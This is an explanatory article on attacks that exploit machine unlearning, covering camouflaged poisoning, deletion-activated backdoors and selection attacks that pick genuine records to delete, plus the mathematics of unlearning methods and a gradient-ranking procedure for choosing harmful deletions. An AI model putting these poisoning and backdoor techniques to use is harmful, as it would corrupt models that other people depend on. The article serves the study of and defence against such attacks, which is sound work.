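# Attacks that exploit machine unlearning without poisoning the training data

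## Machine unlearning, and what an attack without poisoning means

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Deleting a record from a database does not achieve this, because each training example slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and those adjustments remain. *How secure is forgetting?* (Muhammed Shafi K.P., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as complete forgetting, in which the model would process a deleted record as entirely new if given it again.

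An owner who offers unlearning also lets outsiders change the model, because carrying out a contributor's deletion request changes its parameters. A hostile contributor might choose requests that make this change harmful, and researchers have built a good number of attacks on this idea. Many of them begin with bad data slipped into the training set. In some, however, the attacker contributes only genuine records and attacks solely by choosing which of them to have deleted.

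### Why owners unlearn

Privacy law is the most familiar reason for machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased, and official guidance suggests that the duty may extend to models trained on that data, as Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Poison*. Copyright is another reason, because an owner may have to remove what a model learned from protected works before releasing it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, add the need to remove outdated and incorrect records. This matters most in fields like healthcare, navigation and forensics, where a model that still relies on such records is unsafe.

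Owners also use unlearning to protect their models, even though attackers can exploit it. If an owner finds that someone planted malicious records in the training data, unlearning can repair the model without rebuilding it.

### Retraining as the reference point

The obvious way to honour an unlearning request is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. Let D be the full training data. The forget set, D_u, contains the records to be unlearned, and the retain set, D_r, contains the rest of D. If M(D) is the model trained on D, then the goal of unlearning is M(D_r). This model has no leftover traces of the forget set because it was not trained on those records.

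Retraining a large model takes a lot of time and compute, so most research on unlearning looks for a method that needs less and compares the result with M(D_r). Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the examples, so two retrainings on identical data give different models. Unlearning is therefore called exact when its result has the same distribution as a model retrained without the forget set. An owner can achieve this without retraining everything by training separate models on disjoint parts of the data and retraining only the models whose parts held deleted records. Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters of the existing M(D) to bring them close to M(D_r), using less compute than retraining. A few approximate methods come with a mathematical proof of how close they get. Others are supported by experiments, and Muhammed Shafi K.P. and colleagues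 report that these are widely used in practice because they are easier to run and need less compute.

The retrained model M(D_r) can still be unsafe. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considers an owner who discovers only some of the poisoned records in a training set, removes them, and retrains from scratch. The new model then learns the same malicious behaviour from the poisoned records that remain. In the paper's experiments, full retraining healed 40.68% of the poison, compared with 93.72% for a method designed to address poisoned records beyond those identified. Retraining guarantees a model that reflects the retain set, including any flaws in that set and any imbalance created by someone choosing what to remove from it.

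### From a request to a changed model

In the workflow Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, data contributors supply records and a developer trains the model on them. Requesters later ask for data to be deleted, and the server runs an unlearning algorithm. Everyone who queries the service then gets answers from the changed model. One person can be contributor, requester and ordinary user at once. Erasure law tends to combine the first two roles, since people mostly request the deletion of data about themselves.

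*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) adds an inspection before deployment, which is important for security. The provider measures the trained model's performance and checks for signs of poisoning, and only then deploys the model and begins accepting deletion requests. The inspection covers M(D), but deletions later change the model. Unless the provider repeats the inspection after each update, the public uses a model that nobody has inspected.

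### The attacker who may only delete

Most attacks through training data work by poisoning, which means inserting or altering training records before training to corrupt the model. The attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy, make it misclassify one particular input, or plant a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A trigger can be a visible sticker in a photograph or a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice.

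Researchers who study poisoning usually assume that the attacker can add a few records to a large public collection. They could also assume that the attacker can delete records, but Di and colleagues call this assumption "less easily motivated", since a stranger would not normally have the power to remove data from someone else's training set. Unlearning makes the assumption easier to justify because it lets contributors have data deleted, often as a legal right.

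In the threat model of *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has contributed a share of the training data, D_a, and may ask the owner to unlearn any subset of it. In the first of the paper's two attacks, all of D_a is genuine and unaltered, so the attacker can influence the model only by choosing which subset to have unlearned. In the experiments, D_a made up 10% to 50% of the training data, or 5,000 to 25,000 images on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. That is a lot for one member of the public to contribute, and more plausible for a business partner or a group acting together.

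The attacker also wants to look like any other person exercising the right to have their data deleted. Requesting a very large number of deletions or causing a sharp fall in the model's general accuracy would attract attention, so the forget set has to be small and the damage confined, at least when the goal is a backdoor.

Unlearning becomes an attack when it makes the model do worse on inputs other than the deleted records, such as test images bearing a trigger or ordinary inputs from people who made no unlearning request. Worse performance on the deleted records may simply be the intended result of the request.

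Deleting unpoisoned data can harm a model in two ways. First, training examples balance one another, so removing those that held a decision boundary in place may shift the boundary, even if the model is perfectly retrained without them. Second, an approximate unlearning update alters parameters that other inputs also depend on, and it can alter them by more, or in a different direction, than retraining would. An experiment that tests only approximate methods cannot distinguish these two causes.

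The attack also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, which is realistic when owners publish their models and otherwise serves as a worst case. A black-box attacker can only query the model and see its predictions. This attacker usually trains a substitute model on those predictions and plans the deletions against it, hoping they will also work on the original. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume in both settings that the attacker knows which unlearning algorithm the owner uses. They defend this by arguing that disclosing the algorithm makes unlearning more transparent and helps contributors trust the owner, but the assumption still gives the attacker a real advantage.

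### Three families of attack

Attacks that exploit unlearning differ in what the attacker accesses or changes, but these differences are easy to miss because nearly all the attacks end with a deletion request.

| Family | Training data | Records named in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Selection attack | All genuine | Genuine training records that the attacker picks |
| Altered-request attack | All genuine | Changed copies, or records that were never in the training data |
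| Delayed poisoning | Includes records the attacker planted | Usually some or all of the planted records |

The first attack by Liu, Wang and colleagues is a selection attack, as are the deletion attacks in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*. That paper covers one adversary who submits every malicious request at once and another who submits them one after another and must consider what may come later when choosing each one.

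An altered-request attack is possible if the requester uploads the data to be forgotten and the owner runs the unlearning algorithm on it without checking it. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) demonstrates that crafted requests, visually similar to legitimate ones, can cause a catastrophic drop in the updated model's accuracy. Such attacks assume that the owner will accept data that was never in the training set, which *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) illustrates with a model trained on cats and dogs that receives a request to forget a tiger. The paper also notes that this assumption fails in a social network, where a deletion request has to name an existing account that the requester controls. More generally, an owner can check whether the records in a request were in the training set, but this doesn't stop a selection attack, which uses real training records.

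In delayed poisoning, unlike the other families, the attacker corrupts the training data, but the corruption stays dormant until a deletion activates it. This family deserves a closer look because it appeared early and its attacks can be mistaken for ones without poisoning.

### Planted records that wait for a deletion

Di and colleagues introduced camouflaged poisoning in December 2022. The attacker adds two small sets of records to the clean training data: a poison set, which would make the model misclassify one chosen target, and a camouflage set, which cancels the poison. The owner trains on everything and gets a model that classifies the target correctly. The attacker then asks the owner to delete the camouflage set. The owner retrains from scratch on the clean data plus the poison, and the new model misclassifies the target.

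One set of training records can cancel the effect of another. For example, suppose a classifier has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, outputs a score f(x) for an input x, and is trained to minimise the sum of −y·f(x) over all examples. A poison record (x, y) adds −y·f(x) to that sum. A camouflage record with the same x and the opposite label adds +y·f(x), so the two terms cancel whatever the parameters are. Training on the clean data plus both sets is then equivalent to training on the clean data alone. Removing the camouflage restores the poison's term.

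Opposite labels on identical images are easy to spot, and the cancellation is exact only for this loss. For neural networks, Di and colleagues instead kept the labels correct and altered the pixels slightly, by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They tuned the alterations so that learning from the camouflage images would push the parameters toward classifying the target correctly. The poison and camouflage sets were each 0.6% of the size of the clean CIFAR-10 data. Among runs in which the poison had worked, the camouflage worked at least 70% of the time on four network architectures and about 30% of the time on two others. Each figure is coarse because it comes from only a few runs, typically three to ten. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can test attempts privately and deploy only one that succeeded. Ten tries at 20% give roughly a 90% chance of at least one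 success.

The attacker gains control over timing. Di and colleagues imagine a social media platform whose model sorts images into safe and unsafe. An attacker prepares the model to classify one compromising picture of a politician as safe, then waits until shortly before an election to send the deletion request. With ordinary poisoning, the attacker can't choose the moment, because the attack takes effect as soon as the owner deploys the model.

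Perfect unlearning gives no protection in this scenario. The owner did retrain from scratch, but the poison was in the retain set all along, as in Schoepf's half-cleaned data. Alam and colleagues apply the same design to backdoors and reduce what the attacker needs. The attacker can make the poison and camouflage samples offline, without access to the provider's model, and then needs only an ordinary user's ability to request deletions.

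The second attack of Liu, Wang and colleagues also belongs to this family, although it appears in the same paper as their selection attack. They planted a faint trigger in 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Before any deletion, the model assigned 23.0% of triggered test images from other classes to the attacker's class (the attack success rate). An attacker with a tenth of the training data then chose about 2% of the training set to delete, and the rate rose to 45.0%. Deleting the same number of images at random left it at 22.6%. The choice of deletions clearly contributed, but it amplified the effect of a trigger already planted, so these figures are not evidence of what an attacker can do with unpoisoned data.

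### What "clean" refers to

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) presents a "clean unlearning attack" that poisons the training data. The attacker plants a weak malicious signal in the data before training, and the later deletion request amplifies that signal into a working backdoor. "Clean" means that the forget set contains no poison, so the attack does not belong with the selection attacks, despite its name.

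According to *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attack has the model forget clean counterparts of the poisoned images, not the records the attacker submitted for training. If so, the attacker both poisons the training data and requests the deletion of records they did not submit, and an honest contributor would do neither. Zhao and colleagues also reran the attack on CIFAR-10 under their own settings. An update based on the gradients of the deleted records raised the success rate from 22.84% to 41.65%, and an exact method that retrains only the affected parts raised it from 14.28% to 83.49%.

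In their own attack, "clean" refers to the labels instead. Every crafted image keeps its true label, so a person checking the data would find a picture of a dog labelled "dog", but the images themselves are altered. One per cent of the training set carries a trigger and 3% is camouflage, and the attacker later requests the deletion of 250 camouflage images. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate from 12.67% to 87.87% with the gradient-based update, and from 8.91% to 89.01% with sharded retraining, an exact method. In a control experiment without the specially generated camouflage, the trigger already worked 61.74% of the time before any deletion, which shows that training had created the backdoor and deletion uncovered it.

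Zhang, Wang and Wang apply the inject-and-delete pattern to graph neural networks, models that classify the members of a network partly on the basis of their neighbours. The attacker adds new nodes, comparable to fake accounts, and later asks for their removal. The new nodes number 5% of the existing ones and have five links each. On Pubmed, a standard benchmark graph, accuracy was a normal 83.5% with the fake nodes in place. After one approximate unlearning method removed them, it fell to an average of 24.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 14 percentage points. A second approximate method did comparable damage on the same graph, but with a third, accuracy fell only to 68.0%.

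In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker plants fake nodes in the graph and then has all of them deleted. A model retrained on the cleaned graph would not be trained on those nodes, so the attack depends on the error in approximate unlearning. The attacks by Di and colleagues and by Zhao, Li and colleagues remove only the data that was hiding the poison and leave the poison itself in the retain set, so exact unlearning does not stop them.

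"Without poisoning" is therefore best read as meaning that the attacker neither inserted false records into the training data nor altered true ones before training. Selection attacks and altered-request attacks both meet that condition, but only selection attacks also use genuine requests. In a selection attack, inspecting the training set and checking that the requested records were in it would both reveal nothing false.

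## How each unlearning algorithm changes a model

To plan a harmful deletion, an attacker has to predict how the owner's unlearning algorithm will change the model's parameters. Some algorithms shift the parameters by an amount that depends only on the deleted records, while others also use the remaining data. Sharded unlearning retrains only part of the system.

All the unlearning algorithms try to undo training, which minimises a loss. The model's parameters are θ, and the loss on a record z is ℓ(z, θ), a number that is large when the model's output for z is badly wrong. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise the total loss over the training set. It takes many small steps, each against the gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ), which gives the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The learning rate η scales the size of each step.

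### First-order and second-order updates

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, derived two updates that replace faulty training records with corrected ones. Deletion is the special case with no replacement. For a forget set D_u, the first-order update is

θ_new = θ* + τ · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*), summed over the records z in D_u.

The first-order update adds the gradients of the loss on the deleted records back to the model's parameters, because training had moved against them. The owner scales the gradients by a small constant τ, the unlearning rate. The update requires only the current model, the deleted records and one gradient per record. On a small malware classifier, it took 0.02 seconds, while retraining took 6.82 seconds. Its weakness is that τ has no natural value, so Warnecke and colleagues calibrated it with a separate test of whether the model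 had forgotten the records.

A requester can't change τ but can choose which gradients enter the sum, and Liu, Wang and colleagues built their selection attack on that choice. With the usual loss for classifiers, a record's gradient shrinks toward zero as the model's confidence in the correct label rises, so deleting a record the model fits poorly changes the model more than deleting an easy one, which has almost no effect.

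The second-order update replaces τ with the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix describing the curvature of the loss:

θ_new = θ* + H⁻¹ · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

Reaching the new minimum takes only a short step in directions where the loss curves sharply, but may take a long one where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by H⁻¹ adjusts the step for the curvature in each direction, so the owner has nothing to calibrate. The formula comes from calculating how the minimum would move if one record had slightly more weight in the total loss, then extending that change in the opposite direction until the record has no weight.

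Warnecke and colleagues compute H from the loss over the full training set, while Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use only the retain set. Using the retain set makes the update a Newton step, which approximates the retain set's loss with a quadratic function and moves the model to that function's minimum. In that version a requester influences both factors, because deleting records also removes their curvature from H. In either version, a record whose gradient points along a flat direction can move the model a long way, and a direction tends to be flat when few other records constrain the model along it.

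For a model with p parameters trained on n records, forming and inverting the Hessian H takes time proportional to np² + p³ and memory proportional to p². Warnecke and colleagues tested a language model with 3.3 million parameters, whose Hessian would have about 11 trillion entries, or 44 terabytes at four bytes each. They approximated the product of H⁻¹ and the gradients without forming H, and the update took less than 30 seconds. The owner of a small model can store H⁻¹ and reuse it, but the stored inverse becomes less accurate as deletions accumulate.

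For some simple models, the second-order update provably comes close to retraining. Guo and colleagues consider logistic regression, a linear classifier, with a penalty of strength λ on large parameters and inputs scaled to length at most 1. The gradient of the retain set's loss is zero at the retrained model, and after one Newton step its length is at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), whichever record the requester picks. Random noise added to the training loss hides this remainder, so nobody can reliably distinguish the updated model from a retrained one. The worst-case remainder grows in proportion to the number of successive deletions, so a requester who makes enough of them can void the guarantee.

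### Five numbers

A one-parameter model shows how the updates differ. The model is a single number θ, fitted by least squares to the data 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each data point x. The best fit is the average, 2. The point to be deleted is 10, and the gradient of its loss at θ = 2 is 2 − 10 = −8. Each point contributes a curvature of 1, so the Hessian H is 5 for the full data and 4 for the remaining points.

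| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | average of 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second-order, curvature of all five points | 2 − 8/5 | 0.4 |
| Second-order, curvature of the remaining four | 2 − 8/4 | 0 |
| First-order, τ = 0.1 | 2 − 0.1 × 8 | 1.2 |
| First-order, τ = 0.5 | 2 − 0.5 × 8 | −2 |

The Newton step on the remaining four points is exact because a squared loss is quadratic, as Guo and colleagues note for least squares in general. A step that uses all five points covers only four fifths of the distance. The shortfall matters less in large datasets. For example, deleting 1,000 points out of 50,000 would leave this kind of average 2% short of its target.

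The sign is easy to get wrong. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) prints the second-order update with a minus instead of a plus. The minus gives the record more weight, and in this example it would move the fit from 2 to 3.6, toward the point that should be removed.

The first-order update with τ = 0.1 removes too little of the 10's influence. With τ = 0.5 it removes too much, and the result, −2, lies outside the range of the original data, so no choice of deletions followed by retraining could have produced it. An approximate update can therefore produce models that retraining can't, which gives an attacker more possible models to target. The correct value of τ here is 0.25, one divided by the curvature of the remaining points, but using that curvature to set τ makes the update second-order.

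### Why neural networks make both approximations worse

The loss in the example is convex, so it has a single lowest point, and following the slope downhill always leads there. A neural network's loss is not convex and has many low points, long flat stretches, and directions in which it curves downward. Retraining may end at a different low point from the original model, so an update has no single correct answer to approximate.

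A first-order update uses the slope at one point and the same step size, τ, in every direction. In a network, a τ that is too small for a flat direction can still overshoot in a steep one. The slope also changes as the model moves, so larger updates are less reliable.

The main difficulty with second-order updates is inverting the Hessian, H. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that a trained network's Hessian has many eigenvalues at or near zero. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction, and the update divides the gradient's component in that direction by it. A curvature of zero makes the update impossible to compute, and a curvature of 0.001 multiplies that component by a thousand.

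The two standard repairs are to skip the directions with zero curvature, which leaves the tiny eigenvalues in place, or to add a small constant to every eigenvalue, which is called damping. Bui and colleagues found that, without careful tuning, both often produced huge updates that ruined the model. Their method, CureNewton, adds a penalty on the cube of the distance moved, which sets the damping automatically. Larger moves are damped more, which limits overshooting.

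The formulas also assume that training reached an exact minimum, where the gradients of all the records cancel out, but owners often stop training earlier. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) concludes that such second-order updates do not approximate a retrained deep network well in practice. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that even with convexity, when a model has about as many parameters as records, deleting a single record takes at least two Newton steps instead of one.

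These updates can still make a model forget. Warnecke and colleagues planted a telephone number in the training text of their language model, and both updates reduced the risk of extracting it to almost nothing. But that test doesn't measure how much the rest of the model differs from a retrained one, and accuracy did decline as the number of affected records grew.

### Reversing the training steps

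Two other methods start from the steps that training took. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, examine stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small batch of records. From initial weights w₀, the first two steps with one record each are

w₁ = w₀ − η∇ℓ(x₀, w₀) and w₂ = w₁ − η∇ℓ(x₁, w₁).

The second gradient depends on w₁, and therefore on the record used in the first step. Thudi and colleagues approximate this gradient by the gradient at w₀ plus a curvature term for the move from w₀ to w₁. Applying the same approximation to every later step splits the total change in the weights into two sums. The first contains only gradients taken at w₀. The second contains the curvature terms, through which each record affects every later step.

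UnrollSGD reverses only the first sum. If training made m passes through the data in batches of b records, the owner adds

(ηm/b) · ∇ℓ(x, w₀)

to the final weights for each deleted record x. The owner has to store the initial weights and the training settings, and computes one gradient per deleted record.

Removing a record from the second sum as well would be far more expensive. Over t training steps it would take at least t − 1 products of a Hessian and a vector, each costing no less than a gradient. With batches of one record, that is as much work as training again. Thudi and colleagues therefore leave the second sum in place and estimate the resulting error as roughly

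η² · ‖w_t − w₀‖ · σ · (t − 1)/2,

where ‖w_t − w₀‖ is the distance the weights travelled and σ measures the curvature. Long training makes the method worse. They propose adding a penalty during training that keeps the weights closer to their starting point.

UnrollSGD's error can be large in the five-number example. If θ starts at 0 and training uses η = 0.1 with all five points in each batch, θ reaches 1.30 after 10 passes, and UnrollSGD subtracts 2, giving −0.70. After 50 passes θ is 1.99, and UnrollSGD subtracts 10, giving about −8. Retraining without the 10 from the same start would leave θ at 0. The error arises because the four zeros pulled θ back down as the 10 pulled it up, and UnrollSGD cancels only the 10's pulls.

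The requester again chooses which gradients to add, but they are gradients at w₀, so someone who knows only the finished model cannot compute them exactly. If the owner started from a public pretrained model, w₀ is public too, and the requester can compute them.

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, avoid gradients altogether at the time of deletion. During training, the owner logs which records were in each batch and how much that batch changed the parameters. To delete a record, the owner subtracts the logged changes of every batch that contained it:

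θ_new = θ − Σ Δ_i, summed over the affected batches i.

The computation is trivial, but the log is large. Graves and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, so each logged change takes roughly 44 megabytes. A hundred passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128 would produce about 39,000 changes, or 1.7 terabytes. An owner who knows in advance which records people might withdraw can log only the batches that contain those records.

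Subtracting a batch's updates also removes what the model learned from the other 127 records in it. This hardly matters for one deletion, which affects only one batch per pass. But if a requester deletes 1,000 of the 50,000 images at random, about 92% of batches contain at least one of them, and the subtraction undoes most of the training. Graves and colleagues recommend a little further training when many batches are affected. Even for a single batch, the result differs from retraining because later updates were computed from parameters that the batch had already changed.

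In amnesiac unlearning, the requester mainly controls how much training the owner undoes. The requester would need access to the owner's log to choose which batches are undone. Splitting the request into several smaller ones doesn't help, since *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that the resulting model is the same.

### Gradient ascent and language models

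Computing Hessians is infeasible for large language models, and most owners can't afford to retrain one. Many unlearning methods for these models use gradient ascent, which repeats the first-order update many times and recomputes the gradients after each step. The owner continues training on the forget set with the sign of the gradient reversed, so the model becomes steadily worse at predicting those texts. Plain gradient ascent takes about as much computation as fine-tuning on the forget set. It requires only the model and that set, so the requester supplies all the data used to change the model.

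Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. On the five numbers with τ = 0.1, it moves θ from 2 to 1.2, then to 0.32, then to −0.65. After ten steps θ is at −10.7 and accelerating. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model has to forget some of 200 invented authors. During unlearning of 5% of them, the model's general usefulness fell quickly to zero and its answers became gibberish. The loss on a forgotten text has no maximum, and the gradient stays large even after the model has stopped predicting the text, whereas ordinary training slows down as the loss approaches its minimum.

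A common remedy adds a second term to the objective, either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on it. The owner then has to keep retain data, plus a copy of the original model for the penalty, and train on both sets. The retain term usually helps, but it doesn't make retraining the target, and the result depends on how the owner chooses to weight the two terms. On the five numbers, minimising the summed loss on the four zeros minus the loss on the 10 brings θ to −3.33. If the owner instead averages the loss within each set and weights the two averages equally, θ falls without limit.

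Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a replacement. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a text in the forget set, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. By the time the text has become ten times less likely, the multiplier with β = 1 is down to 0.18, and it continues to shrink. Each text therefore stops pushing on the model once the model has mostly forgotten it. On TOFU, NPO was the first approach to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half the data or more. It still diverges in theory, only far more slowly than gradient ascent, and the owner needs the original model to calculate r.

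### SISA

Bourtoule and colleagues introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). SISA divides the data into S disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information exchanged between models during training. For a new input, the owner combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging.

The owner also divides each shard into R slices. The owner trains on the first slice and saves the parameters, then continues on the first two slices and saves again, and so on until the model has trained on the whole shard. To delete a record, the owner goes back to the last parameters saved before that record's slice was added and continues training without the record. For one request, this is at best S(R + 1)/2 times faster than full retraining, when the record is in the last slice. With 20 shards of 10 slices each, that would be 110 times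 faster. The owner has to store all the remaining training data and up to S × R sets of parameters.

The saving disappears when deletions are spread across the shards. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, about 150 deleted records are enough to affect every shard. A requester therefore needs no sophisticated method to make the owner retrain more, and Bui and colleagues cite an attack that does this by spreading requests evenly.

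SISA can't overshoot as the approximate methods do, because it trains every model in the ordinary way on the genuine records that remain. The requester controls only which records each shard loses. Each deletion has a larger effect on a small shard than on the whole dataset. Deleting 250 images from a dataset of 50,000 removes 0.5% of it, but if all 250 were in one of 20 equal shards, that shard would lose 10%. Its model would still have only one vote in 20, and if records are assigned at random, the requester wouldn't normally know which ones share a shard.

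The method also reduces accuracy somewhat, since each model trains on less data. The loss can be small with only three shards. Jasiorski and colleagues measured 94.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.27% for a single model. Combining models is harder for text generation. When Warnecke and colleagues combined several small language models by majority vote, the predictions were inaccurate because each model was producing its own sequence.

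### Which methods remain in use

Retraining, SISA and second-order updates were all still in use in 2025, at least in research. Jasiorski and colleagues used all three that year, along with Fisher unlearning. Fisher unlearning is related to the Newton step, but it replaces the Hessian with a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. For deep networks, Jasiorski and colleagues reduce it to adding calibrated noise to the parameters. First-order updates also remain standard targets for attacks, as in the 2026 experiments of Zhao, Li and colleagues.

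Newer work mostly reduces the computation that second-order updates require or the number of parameters they change. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) looks for a way to estimate a record's influence with less computation, and *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) still builds on the one-step Newton update. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) applies a Newton step to the weights of a network's classifier. This makes the Hessian manageable, but the step itself does not change what the other layers learned from the deleted records.

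*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several successors to SISA. ARCANE divides the data by class, so deleting an example affects only the model for its class. Other designs keep one large shared model and retrain only small add-on modules called adapters.

In language models, NPO has replaced plain gradient ascent as the usual starting point for new methods, though researchers still run gradient ascent for comparison. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) presents NPO as the remedy for gradient ascent's collapse. UnrollSGD and amnesiac unlearning have had less influence on recent work. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists both among popular methods, and Liu, Wang and colleagues attacked UnrollSGD in 2024. Amnesiac unlearning has the clearer practical drawback, because its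 log grows with model size and training length.

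## Choosing genuine records to delete so that a model fails

A contributor who holds 30 training records can request the deletion of any of more than a billion subsets of them. A request picked at random rarely does much harm, so an attacker needs a way to find the harmful ones without trying them all. Much of the evidence on these selection attacks comes from Mengdi Huai's group at Iowa State University, which proposed such a method in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* and later used similar methods against other properties of a model, such as its fairness.

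### An indicator for every record

The attacker gives each record z_p in their possession an indicator ω_p, which is 1 if the request names that record and 0 if it doesn't. The records with ω_p = 1 make up the forget set D_u. The attacker then has to solve

minimise L_adv(θ_u) over the indicators, where θ_u = U(θ*, D, D_u).

Here U is the owner's unlearning algorithm, which turns the trained parameters θ* into θ_u. L_adv is the attacker's loss, which falls as the model gets closer to doing what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the model to assign one test input to a chosen wrong class, the loss is the highest score the model gives any other class minus the score it gives the chosen class, or zero once the chosen class scores highest. Other goals use other losses, such as the distance to an unfair model or the error on inputs that carry a trigger.

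The problem has two levels, because the attacker can't judge a set of records to delete without working out what model unlearning would produce. If the owner retrains, this inner level requires a full training run. If the owner uses a first-order or second-order update, it requires only a single formula, which a white-box attacker can compute in private. Trying every subset is still impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every set of 10 records from 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set, and an unlearning update takes far longer than a microsecond.

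The way round this is to let each indicator take any value between 0 and 1, so that the attacker can improve all of them at once by gradient descent. For the second-order update, the relaxed problem uses

θ_u = θ* + H⁻¹ · Σ s(ω_p) ∇ℓ(z_p, θ*), with s(ω) = 1/(1 + exp(−φ(2ω − 1))).

The function s is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and φ sets its steepness. A record can't be partly deleted, so the curve pushes intermediate values toward 0 or 1. With φ = 10, an indicator of 0.4 counts as 0.12, 0.6 as 0.88, and 0.9 as more than 0.999. When the descent finishes, the attacker requests deletion of every record whose indicator is at least 0.5.

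A steep sigmoid is nearly flat near its ends, so an indicator that drifts toward one end early tends to stay there, even if it is the wrong end. With φ = 10, the slope at 0.9 is roughly 1/750 of the slope at 0.5. Restarting from other random values helps. *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2024) omits the sigmoid, keeps each indicator between 0 and 1, runs 30 steps from each of four random starts, and takes the best result.

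This formulation does not limit how many records the attacker can ask to have deleted, although a large request attracts attention. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues set a limit by requiring the relaxed indicators to add up to a fixed number m and moving them to the nearest values that satisfy this. They were testing unlearning methods by finding the forget sets that are hardest for them, but an attacker who can request only a fixed number of deletions faces the same constraint.

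### Turning the search into a ranking

For first-order unlearning there is a shortcut. Let g_p be the gradient of the training loss on record z_p, and let a be the gradient of the attacker's loss, both taken at the trained parameters θ*. The update moves the parameters by τ · Σ ω_p g_p. Over a short distance, the attacker's loss changes by approximately its gradient times the move, so

L_adv(θ_u) − L_adv(θ*) ≈ τ · Σ ω_p (a · g_p).

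The right-hand side is a sum with one term per record, so the inner product a · g_p is a score for record p that doesn't depend on any other record. To choose k records to delete, the attacker computes every score and takes the records with the k most negative scores.

A negative score means the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Training on such a record moved the model in a direction that raised the attacker's loss, so deleting the record removes some of the model's protection. Training on a record with a positive score helped the attacker, so the attacker should leave it in place.

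Suppose an attacker holds four records, the unlearning rate τ is 0.05, and the attacker's loss is 0.48 before any deletion. The test input changes class when the loss reaches zero. These scores are invented:

| Record | Score a · g_p | Predicted change in the attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −0.30 |
| B | −1 | −0.05 |
| C | +2 | +0.10 |
| D | −4 | −0.20 |

Deleting A and D lowers the loss by 0.50, which is enough for the attack to succeed. Deleting all four records lowers it by only 0.45, because deleting C raises the loss, and the attack fails. A and D are the only one of the six possible pairs that works, so deleting two records at random would succeed one time in six.

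The same reasoning applies to other updates. For a second-order update with a fixed Hessian, the score becomes a · H⁻¹g_p, and for UnrollSGD the attacker computes g_p at the initial weights. Statisticians already rank records this way to check whether a few observations drive a published result, as *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, start from the same approximation but divide by the lengths of the two gradients to maximise the alignment between the whole update and the direction the attacker wants. The length of the update depends on all the chosen records, so a set's score is no longer the sum of its records' scores. The attack therefore goes back to relaxed indicators and random restarts.

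### When the ranking fails

The approximation holds only near θ* because it leaves out a term of about ½ · dᵀKd, where d is the change in the parameters and K is the curvature of the attacker's loss. Doubling d doubles the predicted effect but quadruples this error. In the example, A and D succeed by a margin of only 0.02, so an error of slightly more than 4% could make the attack fail. *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting* proves that retraining moves the parameters by at most a constant times the share of records deleted, provided that the training loss has a bounded slope and is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a minimum amount everywhere. Small requests therefore change the parameters only slightly in such models, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

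Deleted records can also interact. Under a first-order update, the parameter change is an exact sum of the records' individual contributions, so they interact only through the curvature term. Under retraining, the effect of deleting one record depends on which others have been deleted.

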